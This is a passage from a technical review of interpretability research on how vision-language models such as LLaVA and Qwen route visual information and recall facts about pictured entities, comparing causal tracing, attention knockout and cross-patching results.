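The paper describes this as a contrast between early and middle layers, but both ranges fall within the first quarter of a 32-layer model. The three-layer gap between them is also smaller than the five-layer window that Vicuna required, and restoring five layers at once doesn't locate the effect precisely enough to confirm that gap. The difference in window size is the clearer result.

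In LLaVA, a window of three layers gave the most consistent traces across all three parts of VQA-Constraints. Restoring early attention layers also recovered the answer, though with a one-layer window the effect was weaker than for MLP layers. Multimodal Phi-2 showed a similar early pattern, but the evidence is limited to traces of individual questions, and in one of these no attention layer had an effect.

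The attention contributions suggest how information enters and leaves these layers. In all three parts of the dataset, the largest contributions to the pointing phrase in LLaVA's first attention layer came from about the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. The contribution from the pointing phrase to the answer position was largest in layers 16 and 17, which resembles extraction in text-only models.

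Contributions in layers 16 and 17 were also larger when LLaVA answered correctly. As a predictor of whether an answer would be right, they scored 0.63 on Multimodal Known, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's probability for its own answer was a better predictor, at 0.76, but it is only available after the last layer.

### Questions with two constraints

For questions with both a visual and a text constraint, Basu and colleagues traced the text constraint, such as "2006". They found an effect only with a window of at least six layers, and the layers involved extended from the early part of the model into the middle. This was true of both MLP and attention layers. They conclude that the model needs more parametric memory to satisfy two constraints than one.

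Window size, the number of adjacent layers whose outputs an experimenter has to copy before the answer changes, is a questionable measure of memory. It measures how widely the effect is spread across layers rather than how much the model has stored. Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring a window of layers together produces sharper peaks than adding up the effects of restoring each layer separately, which makes results from different window sizes hard to compare.

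The position could also explain the wider spread. In "Name a movie directed by this director in year 2006?", the year comes after "this director", so its vector can take in information about the director. Restoring the vector at "2006" may therefore return a combination of director and year that the model builds up over many layers. The sample is also much smaller, with 150 two-constraint questions from OK-VQA and 500 from Multimodal Movies.

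### The last image tokens

Basu and colleagues suggest that the last 36 image tokens may summarize the information in the picture that is relevant to the question. LLaVA's design makes this unlikely. The contributions peak in the first attention layer, which receives the image tokens directly from the adapter, and neither the vision encoder nor the adapter has access to the question.

The slides propose instead that the projection layer, LLaVA's adapter, gathers most of the visual information into the late tokens. But this adapter transforms each image token separately, so it can't move information between them. Only the vision encoder could have gathered it there. In LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, the last 36 tokens correspond to the bottom row of the picture and half the row above it.

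Position is a simpler explanation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 examples and found that text tokens attend more to later image tokens. They attribute this to rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens and weakens attention over longer distances. The bias is present from the first layer and is strongest in the early layers. *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports almost identical attention patterns for image captioning and for reading text in pictures, with attention again higher toward the end of the image. In an example from *ASAP* (2026), a model had to count cars, and keeping only the most attended image tokens preserved the bottom of the picture but lost a car in the background.

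Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the tokens that receive more attention are more useful. They kept only one quarter of the image tokens at a time and measured accuracy on four benchmarks. In the early layers, tokens from the center of the picture gave better results than the later tokens, which received the most attention. The benchmarks didn't focus on recalling facts, and a quarter of the tokens is four times as many as the 36 that Basu and colleagues identified. Still, the result makes it doubtful that large contributions from the end of the image show where the useful information is.

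Another possible explanation is that some image tokens have unusually long vectors. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites such tokens as an alternative explanation when a few image tokens appear to carry most of the information. These tokens would score highly on a measure based on vector length, but that wouldn't explain why they are always at the end. Blocking attention to the last 36 tokens, and then to 36 others, would show whether the answer depends on the last 36.

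### What the restored layer brings back

The main claim, that LLaVA retrieves facts in MLP layers 1 to 4, depends on what the restored activation contains. There are at least three possibilities:

- Recall: the vector at "this building" already identifies the Space Needle, and the MLP layers add "Seattle" to it.
- Uptake: attention has brought information about the picture to "this building", and the MLP layers process it, but the model recalls the city later or elsewhere.
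- Pointing: the restored output only makes the position represent "this building" again, and later layers then get the answer from the picture.

The replacement method can't show whether a restored activation contains information about the Space Needle or only the phrase that refers to it. The photograph is intact in the corrupted run, so the model lacks only that phrase. Restoring the phrase could be enough to bring back "Seattle", even if the activation contained nothing about the tower.

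Early MLP layers would be a natural place for such an effect. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so they disregard the large effects in the first three layers. LLaVA has a different backbone, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Asking about "this building" instead of naming it could also explain the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna. The phrase has a simple meaning that the model can represent almost immediately, and restoring one layer at its last word may recover most of that meaning. With a name like "Space Needle", restoring one layer at the last token leaves the earlier tokens of the name wrong. The text prompt would then require restoring a wider window of layers, and somewhat later ones, even if both models recalled the fact in the same place.

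To test this, an experimenter could show the model a photograph of the CN Tower, ask about "this building", and store the activation at that phrase. They would then insert it into the corrupted run, where the photograph shows the Space Needle and the question names the Taj Mahal. If the activation only restores the reference to the picture, the answer should be "Seattle". If it carries information from the CN Tower photograph, the answer should move toward "Toronto", though this could reflect either the tower's identity or its city.

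For the recall explanation to hold, LLaVA would also have to recognize a building from its image tokens very quickly and retrieve its city by layer 4. That is about where the effect for a named entity begins in Vicuna. *Too Late to Recall* patched the image tokens in LLaVA-style models and found no early recall site.

There is better evidence that text tokens take up information from the image, though not specifically in the early layers. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model received random noise as its image, together with the text-token vectors from a run with the real picture. The model recovered the right answer, so the text tokens contained enough information about the picture to answer the question. When the model instead received a second real picture, the image tokens had more influence than the text tokens.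 The researchers patched the text tokens across all layers, so the result doesn't show in which layers they take up the information. The tasks were also visual, such as judging spatial relations, rather than factual.

Li and colleagues provide the closest comparison for timing. They disturbed the picture and kept the words the same. In the early layers, the MLP effects were at the image tokens covering the object. The words naming the object became important only in the intermediate layers, followed by the answer position. This pattern would be expected if the early effect at "this building" comes from changing the phrase rather than from retrieving a fact. However, their questions asked only whether an object was present, so the results don't establish where LLaVA recalls a fact about it.

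## The path from image tokens to the answer position

Attention can bring information about the picture to the answer position straight from the image tokens or by way of other tokens. Researchers have found evidence for three routes:

1. Direct route: the answer position attends to the image tokens and takes the information from them.
2. Text-mediated route: the words of the question attend to the image tokens, and the answer position then reads the information from those words.
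3. Marker route: the tokens after the question, which mark the start of the model's reply, collect the information from the image tokens and pass it on.

The route limits where the model can recall that the tower is in Seattle. On the text-mediated route, the tower's identity could move into the tokens for "this building", and MLP layers could then enrich those tokens as they would a name. On the direct route, the model has to recall the city either at the image tokens, before their information moves to the answer position, or at the answer position afterwards. The main experiments on these routes used questions about objects, colors, positions and numbers, not factual knowledge, so any conclusion about recall is an inference.

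### Blocking attention in LLaVA models

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied attention knockout to four LLaVA models. Their questions come from GQA, a benchmark about photographs of everyday scenes. The six question types cover attributes, categories and relations but no stored facts. Three types offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Others are open, as in "In which part of the image is the dog?" The types average about 920 questions, and the team analyzed only those that the model answered correctly.

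For each layer, they blocked a connection in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer. A change of −60%, for example, would take the probability from 0.90 to 0.36. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they found the following:

- Blocking the answer position from the image tokens had little effect. Only the type that includes the question about the dog showed a slight drop.
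- Blocking the answer position from the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers.
- Blocking the question from the image tokens lowered it by about 60% on average in the lowest layers. Around layer 10 there was another drop, which averaged about 21% in four of the six types.

They then separated the image tokens that cover the objects mentioned in the question from the rest. The other tokens accounted for most of the early drop, and the object tokens for most of the drop around layer 10. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues conclude that general information about the whole picture moves into the question tokens first, followed by details of the relevant objects, and that the combined information reaches the answer position in the middle layers. The logit lens results fit this order, because the right answer's probability at the answer position rises from near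 zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model. The other three models gave similar results.

The early drop may come from the first layer alone. It appears for windows centered on layers 0 to about 4, the only nine-layer windows that include the first layer. Basu and colleagues also found the largest contributions from the image to the pointing phrase in LLaVA's first attention layer. If that early information is mostly about the scene in general, "this building" probably does not yet identify the Space Needle by layer 4. This argument is weaker for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where less of the early information came from outside the relevant objects.

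The drop in performance from blocking the answer position's access to the question is harder to interpret. The question tokens contain the question itself as well as any information they have taken from the image, so blocking access to them will hurt performance even if all the visual information reaches the answer position by another route. The evidence that visual information passes through the question tokens therefore comes mainly from cutting the link between the image and the question.

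Two other studies support that route. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel stopped the generated tokens from attending to the image tokens, and the model still wrote descriptive answers using only the image information already in the query tokens. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that also processes sound. Blocking the question's access to audio and video caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking the answer position's access caused almost none.

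### Removing and decoding the object's tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, reached a different conclusion for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first asked which image tokens hold the information about an object. From the COCO photograph dataset, they chose pictures with a small object that the model could identify, but not once noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average image token before the language model's first layer. To test the effect, they asked the model for a description, whether the object was present, and a specific question such as "What is on the bed?"

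The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong in LLaVA-1.5.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Covering the object and its immediate surroundings | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Rated most important by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Chosen at random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
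| With unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The information is concentrated where the object is. Removing about 33 of the 576 tokens made most identifications fail, although hundreds of others remained, usually including those at the end of the image. This is further evidence against the idea that the last 36 tokens hold a summary of the picture. The sample may be small. Neo and colleagues assembled 4,318 photographs, but the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests about 40 photographs. The results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model, show the same pattern.

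They next applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In the later layers, the vectors at many of these tokens decode to words for the part of the picture they cover. On a patterned sweater, some decode to "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross". In 170 photographs with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of an object's tokens decoded to its name in the best layer for that photograph, which was around layer 26. The share was 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B.

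Neo and colleagues used attention knockout on 100 specific questions to trace how information moves from an object's image tokens to the answer position. They stopped the answer position from attending to the object's tokens and those immediately around them. Accuracy did not change when they did this in layers 1 to 10, but it fell to 82% of its original level in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% when they blocked all layers. They conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the image tokens in the middle to late layers, as text-only models extract facts from a subject's tokens. The comparison with factual recall is only an analogy, since they tested object identification and not stored facts. The model also kept two-thirds of its accuracy with the connection blocked at every layer, so some of the information must have reached the answer position by another route.

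The same experiment tested Basu and colleagues' suggestion about the end of the image. Neo and colleagues blocked the 24 image tokens in the last row from attending to the rest of the image, and accuracy did not change. LLaVA's language model therefore doesn't need to collect a summary in that row, at least for naming objects, though the vision encoder may already have placed one there.

### Swapping the picture but not the question

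A knockout shows whether a model can answer without a connection, not whether it normally uses that connection. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues used patching to separate the two questions. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they repeated the core experiments on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Researchers paired pictures that give different answers to the same question, such as a triangle and a circle when the question asks for the shape. They ran the model on the triangle but replaced the vectors at the question's words, in every layer, with those from the circle run. If the model answers "circle", it took the shape from those vectors, and if it answers "triangle", it took the shape from the image tokens. The question is identical in both runs, so the vectors at its words differ only in what they have absorbed from the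 picture, and replacing them does not cut the model off from the question.

The experiments covered recognition (what is the object?), spatial relations (where is one object relative to another?) and localization (where in the image is the object?), each with simple drawn shapes and with natural images. The table shows the patching results for Qwen3-VL-4B and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from blocking attention in all layers.

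| Task | Images | Answers that follow the patched words | Change when words can't attend to image | Change when answer position can't attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Relations | Shapes | 98.0% | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4% | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Natural | 89.9% | −18.3 | +3.6 |

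Information took the direct route in recognition questions and the text-mediated route in relation questions. Salazar and colleagues patched one layer at a time and found that the words in a recognition question had no effect at any layer. In relation questions, the influence moved from the image tokens to the question's words in the intermediate layers, and then to the answer position. In localization questions, information took the direct route for shapes and the text-mediated route for natural scenes, perhaps because a natural scene contains other objects and the model has to find the right one first. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed mainly in using the text-mediated route for localization with shapes too.

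The last column shows why knockouts alone can mislead. Patching indicates that recognition normally runs straight from the image tokens to the answer position, yet cutting that connection did not lower accuracy. When the direct route is blocked, the model can use information already present in the words. It also seems able to compensate when the route through the words is blocked. In relation questions about shapes, 98% of answers followed the words, but accuracy fell by only 10.5 points when the words were cut off from the image, so the model relied mostly on another route.

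The prompt also affects the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in a recognition question, patching the words in the middle layers began to change the answer. Rewording the question without changing the task did not alter the route. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) found something similar with video. When two 7-billion-parameter models chose between two Italian sentences that differed in one detail, visual information entered the text mainly at the candidate sentences.

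These findings partly reconcile the two LLaVA studies. Three of the six question types in Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' data list the options, and others ask the model to compare two objects. Only the type that asks open questions about one object showed a slight direct effect. Neo and colleagues asked what an object was without listing options, which favors the direct route.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's results are still hard to explain. In the shape recognition task, patching the question tokens had little effect, but blocking their access to the image lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same score as with no image. LLaVA's question tokens may need general information from the image even though they don't pass on the object's identity. This could be the early effect that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues attribute mostly to tokens outside the relevant objects. Alternatively, blocking access in every layer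 may put the model in such an unusual state that it fails for unrelated reasons. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Patching colors and numbers

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patched nine VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana, and asked for the color. They then replaced vectors from these runs with vectors from runs on normally colored objects, and counted how often the answer changed, for example from "blue" to "yellow".

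They patched at one layer per model, near the point where the logit lens at the answer position first favors the pictured color over the usual one. This point lay between 36% and 71% of the way through, depending on the model. On 100 pictures per model, the results were:

- Replacing the vectors at all tokens changed 60 to 84 answers.
- Replacing only the image tokens changed 51 to 84.
- Replacing only the text tokens changed 0 to 2.
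- Replacing only the last token changed 0 or 1.

In seven of the nine models, the image tokens alone had at least 97% of the full effect. The exceptions were Qwen2-VL-7B, with 70%, and InternVL2-8B, with 81%. Larger versions of both reached 100%. So for a question about the color of a single object, the image tokens still hold the decisive information well into the model, which fits the direct route.

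The experiment tested color perception rather than factual recall, but the model would also answer "yellow" from memory. A changed answer could therefore mean either that the model read yellow from the new vectors or that it lost the blue and fell back on its stored association between bananas and yellow.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also conclude that patching the last token, a common technique for text-only models, does not work for VLMs because visual information is spread over many tokens. The choice of layer is a more likely reason, because later layers can overwrite the patched value if they are still reading from the image tokens.

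*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on counting. It used pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots and patched the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B one at a time. Before layer 15, replacing the image tokens changed the answer, but replacing the last prompt token did not. From layer 15, the influence of the image tokens fell sharply, and that of the last token rose to a peak at layer 23. The words of the question had a negligible effect at every layer. Patching the last token therefore works in this VLM, provided that it is done after the information has reached that token.

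### The tokens after the question

In most chat models, a few tokens follow the question in the prompt to mark the start of the assistant's reply, and the answer position is the last of them. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families to name the main object in a picture with one word, and found that the tokens after the question matter.

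Switching off a single attention head's access to the image had little effect, presumably because other heads can compensate. They therefore switched off many random combinations of heads, recorded how the answer's logit changed, and fitted a linear model that estimates each head's contribution:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

Here $x$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which heads are intact, $\theta$ holds the estimated contributions and $b$ is a constant. The linear model explained more than 77% of the variation on average in every VLM. The heads that mattered most were in the middle to late layers, and they weren't always the ones that attended most to the image.

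Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to individual tokens and found that the meaning of the question first spreads to the reply markers and the answer position. Information from the image then moves to those same tokens. Geva and colleagues found a similar order in text, where the answer position picks up the relation before it gets information from the subject. Kim and colleagues' task was again object recognition, so the similarity is in how the model gathers information and doesn't show whether the image tokens supply a stored fact.

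The marker route also affects how to interpret Salazar and colleagues' results. They left all template tokens, including reply markers, out of both the image group and the text group, so they never patched or blocked these tokens. When they cut the answer position off from the image tokens, information could still have reached it through the reply markers instead of the question's words. They raise this possibility to explain why cutting the answer position off from the question had so little effect. The apparent switch to the text-mediated route may therefore be partly due to information passing through one or two reply markers.

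### Where a stored fact could enter

"In which city is this building?" resembles a recognition question in that it is open and concerns one entity. If it follows the direct route, the words "this building" would contain little about which building the picture shows. That would favor the view that Basu and colleagues' early effect only restores the reference to the picture. Patching recognition questions in Qwen3-VL-4B supports this view, because the words in those questions did not carry the object's identity to the answer.

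Answering a factual question also requires a step beyond recognition. Salazar and colleagues suggest that models may read simple attributes directly from the image tokens and use the question's words to combine pieces of information. Recalling which city a pictured tower is in could fit either description. It involves no comparison between objects, but the city is not visible in the image, so the model must do more than read an attribute.

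Each route leaves a different number of layers for that extra step. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the direct route had the largest effect in layers 15 to 24 of 32. If the answer position receives only the tower's identity there, the model has to recall "Seattle" in the remaining layers. That is late, since even the deeper backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found for named entities in Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, finish earlier on average. Recall at the image tokens would avoid this delay if those tokens represent the identity early enough.

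The text-mediated route could leave more layers for recall. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, details of the relevant objects reach the question's words around layer 10 of 40, and later MLP layers could still add facts at those words. This recall would happen later than the early enrichment of a name, but it could coincide with the backup routes. No result so far shows that the words receive an identity specific enough to trigger recall, such as "Space Needle" instead of "tower".

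The form of the test question may influence which route a model takes. Listing answer options moved recognition toward the text-mediated route in Qwen3-VL-4B, and Ashok and colleagues gave LLaVA four options when they examined its internal state. The rise they saw in layers 15 to 25 may therefore not describe how LLaVA answers an open question. Patching and knockout on open factual questions, such as those in PopVQA, can show more directly whether the identity arrives in time.

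## The layer at which an image's identity is settled

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that even when VLMs could name a pictured entity, they answered questions about it less accurately than when the question gave its name. Their remaining-depth hypothesis is that identifying the entity takes so many layers that too few are left for recalling the fact. For example, if the Space Needle's identity reaches the text only in layer 20 of 32, the model has twelve layers left to recall "Seattle". They tried to find the layer at which the identity reaches the text.

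### PopVQA

The team first built PopVQA, a collection of 15,395 entity-image pairs. Celebrities make up 63.6% of it, landmarks 18%, paintings 14.6% and brand logos 3.8%. The team chose entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, that had many page views because models are more likely to recognize them.

Wikidata stores each fact as a triplet, such as (Robin Williams, spouse, Marsha Garces). Hand-written templates turn a triplet into a question with two wordings. One names the entity ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and the other refers to the picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"). Every entity has at least two questions. The team removed questions answerable from the picture alone, such as a person's eye color, but admits that some clues remain, such as a national jersey that can suggest an athlete's native language.

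Before asking these questions, Cohen and colleagues showed the model the picture with a prompt such as "Identify by name the subject in this image." They tested the model only on entities it named correctly. Ashok and colleagues used a similar first filter, but they also removed facts that the model lacked. PopVQA keeps those facts, so accuracy on questions that name the entity measures how much the model knows and sets a ceiling for questions that show its picture.

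| Model | Entities identified | Accuracy, pictured | Accuracy, named | Drop | Share of named accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 0.276 | 0.453 | 0.177 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 0.216 | 0.378 | 0.163 | 43% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 0.201 | 0.377 | 0.176 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 0.534 | 0.656 | 0.121 | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 0.433 | 0.476 | 0.043 | 9% |

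The accuracies are averages over entities, and the last column is derived from the others. LLaVA-MORE-8B combines Llama 3.1 8B with either the CLIP or the SigLIP vision encoder. According to the paper's text, the SigLIP version identifies considerably more entities than the CLIP version, but the paper's table shows it identifying fewer.

Each row covers a different set of entities, which makes the models hard to compare. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified only 925 entities, 6% of PopVQA, and 343 of them were logos. Logos often contain the brand's name, so the model may have read some of these names instead of recognizing the design. On the 168 landmarks it identified, the group closest to the Space Needle, accuracy fell from 0.502 to 0.280.

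Qwen2-VL's drop is small partly because of the paintings, on which it did better with the picture (0.445) than with the title (0.276), probably because a painting's appearance helps it guess some answers. Without the paintings, its drop would be about 0.07 instead of 0.043.

### Cross-patching

To find out when an entity's identity leaves the image tokens, Cohen and colleagues swapped those tokens between two runs of the same model. They call this cross-patching. With the Space Needle as the original entity and the Eiffel Tower as the injected one, it works like this:

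1. Show the model the Eiffel Tower, ask it to identify the subject, and store the vectors at all the image tokens at a chosen layer.
2. Show it the Space Needle with the same request. At the same layer, overwrite the image-token vectors with the stored ones and leave the text tokens alone.
3. Let the model finish and record which of the two names it gives.
4. Repeat for every layer and for many pairs of entities.

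Swapping the vectors at the very start is equivalent to swapping the pictures, so the model should answer "Eiffel Tower". Swapping them near the end should change nothing, because the text positions have already received the information needed to answer "Space Needle". Somewhere in between, the answer switches from the injected entity to the original one.

That switch came at about layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 24 in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP. All three models have 32 layers. The switch was abrupt in LLaVA-1.5-7B and gradual in the CLIP version of LLaVA-MORE. From about layer 25 onward, the swap no longer reliably affected the answer in any of them.

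The team also paired entities of different types in LLaVA-1.5-7B, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo. When they made the swap at layer 14 or earlier, the model named the injected entity every time. Even at layer 14, after the text positions had had more than a dozen layers to read LeBron James from the image tokens, the model still answered "Spotify".

This bears on Basu and colleagues' claim that LLaVA retrieves facts about a pictured entity in MLP layers 1 to 4. If the identity were settled in the text tokens that early, some trace of it should survive a swap at layer 14. But later information could override earlier information, so cross-patching doesn't rule out an early identification. It does show that an early identification doesn't determine the name the model gives.

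The switching layer is an upper bound on when identification happens. The image tokens could already represent the Space Needle at layer 5, but if the model doesn't use that information until layer 20, cross-patching would still give a switching layer of 20.

### Freezing the image tokens

A second experiment tested whether the image tokens contain the identity earlier. Cohen and colleagues copied the image-token vectors from a source layer into every later layer up to about layer 20. This stops the language model from processing the image further, but the text tokens can still attend to it. If the model can still name the Space Needle when the vectors are copied from layer 5, the image tokens held enough information by that layer.

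In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each additional layer of image-token processing let the model identify more entities. The two LLaVA-MORE models reached the same level with 4 to 10 fewer layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B matched them when the image tokens were frozen from layer 13. Even when the tokens were frozen from layer 0, the SigLIP version identified almost 50% of its entities and the CLIP version over 30%. For those entities, the vision encoder and the adapter had supplied enough information for a name before the language model processed the image tokens.

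These percentages probably understate how early the identity is available. Later layers normally receive a more processed vector than the frozen one, so a model could fail even if the frozen vector contained the identity.

So for many entities in LLaVA-MORE, the switch happens late because the text positions take the entity's identity from the image tokens only in the middle layers. The image tokens could have encoded that identity from the start.

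### Blocking the text from the image

Attention knockouts in the paper's appendix support the same timing for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The prompt again asked for the entity's name. Cohen and colleagues blocked all question tokens and generated tokens from attending to the image tokens, in two ways:

- From a starting layer to the end of the model. Blocking the second half of the layers or more made identification collapse, while blocking only the last third had a minimal effect. The sharp change came in layers 15 to 20.
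- From the first layer up to an end layer. Accuracy began to fall right away, fell faster around the middle layers and then collapsed. The model could still name most entities when it started reading the image fairly late.

The first result overlaps with the layers that mattered most in Neo and colleagues' knockouts on the same model.

Results varied a lot between pictures in the second test. The model still named LeBron James from a photograph when the block covered the layers up to 10. When the block extended to layer 19, it described a man holding a basketball, and at 22 it briefly gave the name again. With a photograph of Donald Trump, the model stopped giving the name once the block covered about five layers, and described a man in a suit in front of a microphone. An average over entities therefore hides large differences in how much early reading the model needs to name them.

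### The parallel with two-hop questions in text

The remaining-depth hypothesis draws on *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), a study of text-only models that built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, and then recall Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, much like the Space Needle in a question about "this building".

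They tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer with part of the prompt missing. They then compared the questions that the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. PopVQA's identification check similarly ensures that the model can complete the first step.

Biran and colleagues read the vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a separate prompt that lists entities with short descriptions and has the model continue the list. If the continuation names Lennon, the vector encodes him. For questions that LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, they could first read Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at the last token of the prompt at layer 16.2.

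The bridge entity reportedly generally appears later when the model fails, but the evidence is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and 11.9 when it failed. In LLaMA 2 7B the average moved by only 0.2 layers, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases. Better evidence comes from back-patching, an intervention that copies vectors from later layers into earlier ones. It corrected 32% to 66% of the failures when the researchers could choose the best pair of layers for each question.

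Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, questioned whether text models work through such questions step by step. In questions with three or four steps, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B often had the final answer available no later than the intermediate entities. The team found no such reversal for two-step questions, so this objection does not affect the parallel with pictured entities. The exact layers are less certain. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues place the bridge entity at layer 4.61 and the answer at layer 10.11, while Biran and colleagues, using different questions, place them at 8.9 and 13.5.

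Models appear to identify pictured entities later still. Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the prompt's last token from layer 15.3 on average in LLaMA 2 7B and 14.3 in LLaMA 3 8B. Cross-patching gave layer 20 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose backbone is from the LLaMA 2 family, and layers 17 and 24 for the two models built on Llama 3.1. Part of the difference comes from the methods, because Patchscopes finds the first layer at which the identity is readable and cross-patching finds the layer after which replacing it no longer has an effect.

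The two cases also differ in input order. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before "Imagine", so the model can start retrieving the spouse at that word. In LLaVA, the image comes before the question, so the model processes the image tokens without information from the question.

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied a text format closer to that arrangement, "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". On 568 questions in which all three entities were people, Llama-2-7B gave the right person in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (here Mozart's mother) in 42.4%, and the answer for the first person (here Mozart's own spouse) in the remaining 5.3%.

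### Evidence for the remaining-depth hypothesis

Similarly, when LLaVA is asked for the spouse, parent, sibling or child of the person in an image, a common wrong answer is that person's own name. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the identity reached the later tokens with too few layers left to use it, so the model could only repeat the name.

They don't report how often this happens, or how often the models do the same when the question names the person. The wording may also contribute, since "the subject of this image" closely resembles the request to identify the subject, and a model could be answering that simpler request. The pictured person's name is also the right type of answer, because the answer to each of these questions is a person.

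The Mozart experiment suggests another cause. In the failed cases, the model extracted information about the bridge entity at layer 28, and the few remaining layers raised the score of the right answer, but they raised the bridge entity's score even more. Yu and colleagues say their results agree only partially with the account of Biran and colleagues, because the remaining layers could still work on the second step, but the bridge entity already in place outweighed the result.

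The other main piece of evidence is that LLaVA-1.6-34B, a deeper model, loses 18% of its accuracy when entities are shown rather than named, compared with 39% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But it also has about five times as many parameters and can use up to five times as many image tokens. Cohen and colleagues didn't run cross-patching on it, so it is unclear how many layers it has left after it identifies an entity.

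More layers don't necessarily give a model more room for the second step. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examined Llama and Qwen 3 models on two-hop questions and arithmetic. It found that the second half of the layers had little effect in the Llama models, and that later steps of a computation did not use deeper layers in either family. Training may be a better explanation of the differences between models. Qwen2-VL lost the least, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to newer training methods that also update the vision encoder.

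### Evidence against it

If the number of remaining layers determined the loss, a model that reads the identity earlier should lose less. The three traced models don't show this:

| Model | Layer where the answer switches | Layers left | Share of named accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 17 | 15 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 12 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 24 | 8 | 43% |

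The two LLaVA-MORE models are the best comparison because they share a backbone. The SigLIP version had seven more layers available and still lost slightly more. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because there are three models and each has a different set of entities.

Cohen and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing entities within each LLaVA-MORE model. They called an entity "early" if the model could still identify it when they froze the image tokens before layer 5, and "late" if it needed more processing.

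| Model | Entities | Accuracy, pictured | Accuracy, named | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | Early | 0.260 | 0.442 | 0.182 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | Late | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.154 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | Early | 0.234 | 0.417 | 0.183 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | Late | 0.168 | 0.338 | 0.170 |

The models answered more questions correctly about entities they recognized early, whether the entity was named or pictured. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models recognize an entity sooner when they know it better, not that early recognition improves recall. The drop in accuracy from names to pictures is larger for early entities in absolute terms. As a share of accuracy with names, it is slightly smaller for them (41% against 44% for CLIP, and 44% against 50% for SigLIP), so early recognition may help slightly at most.

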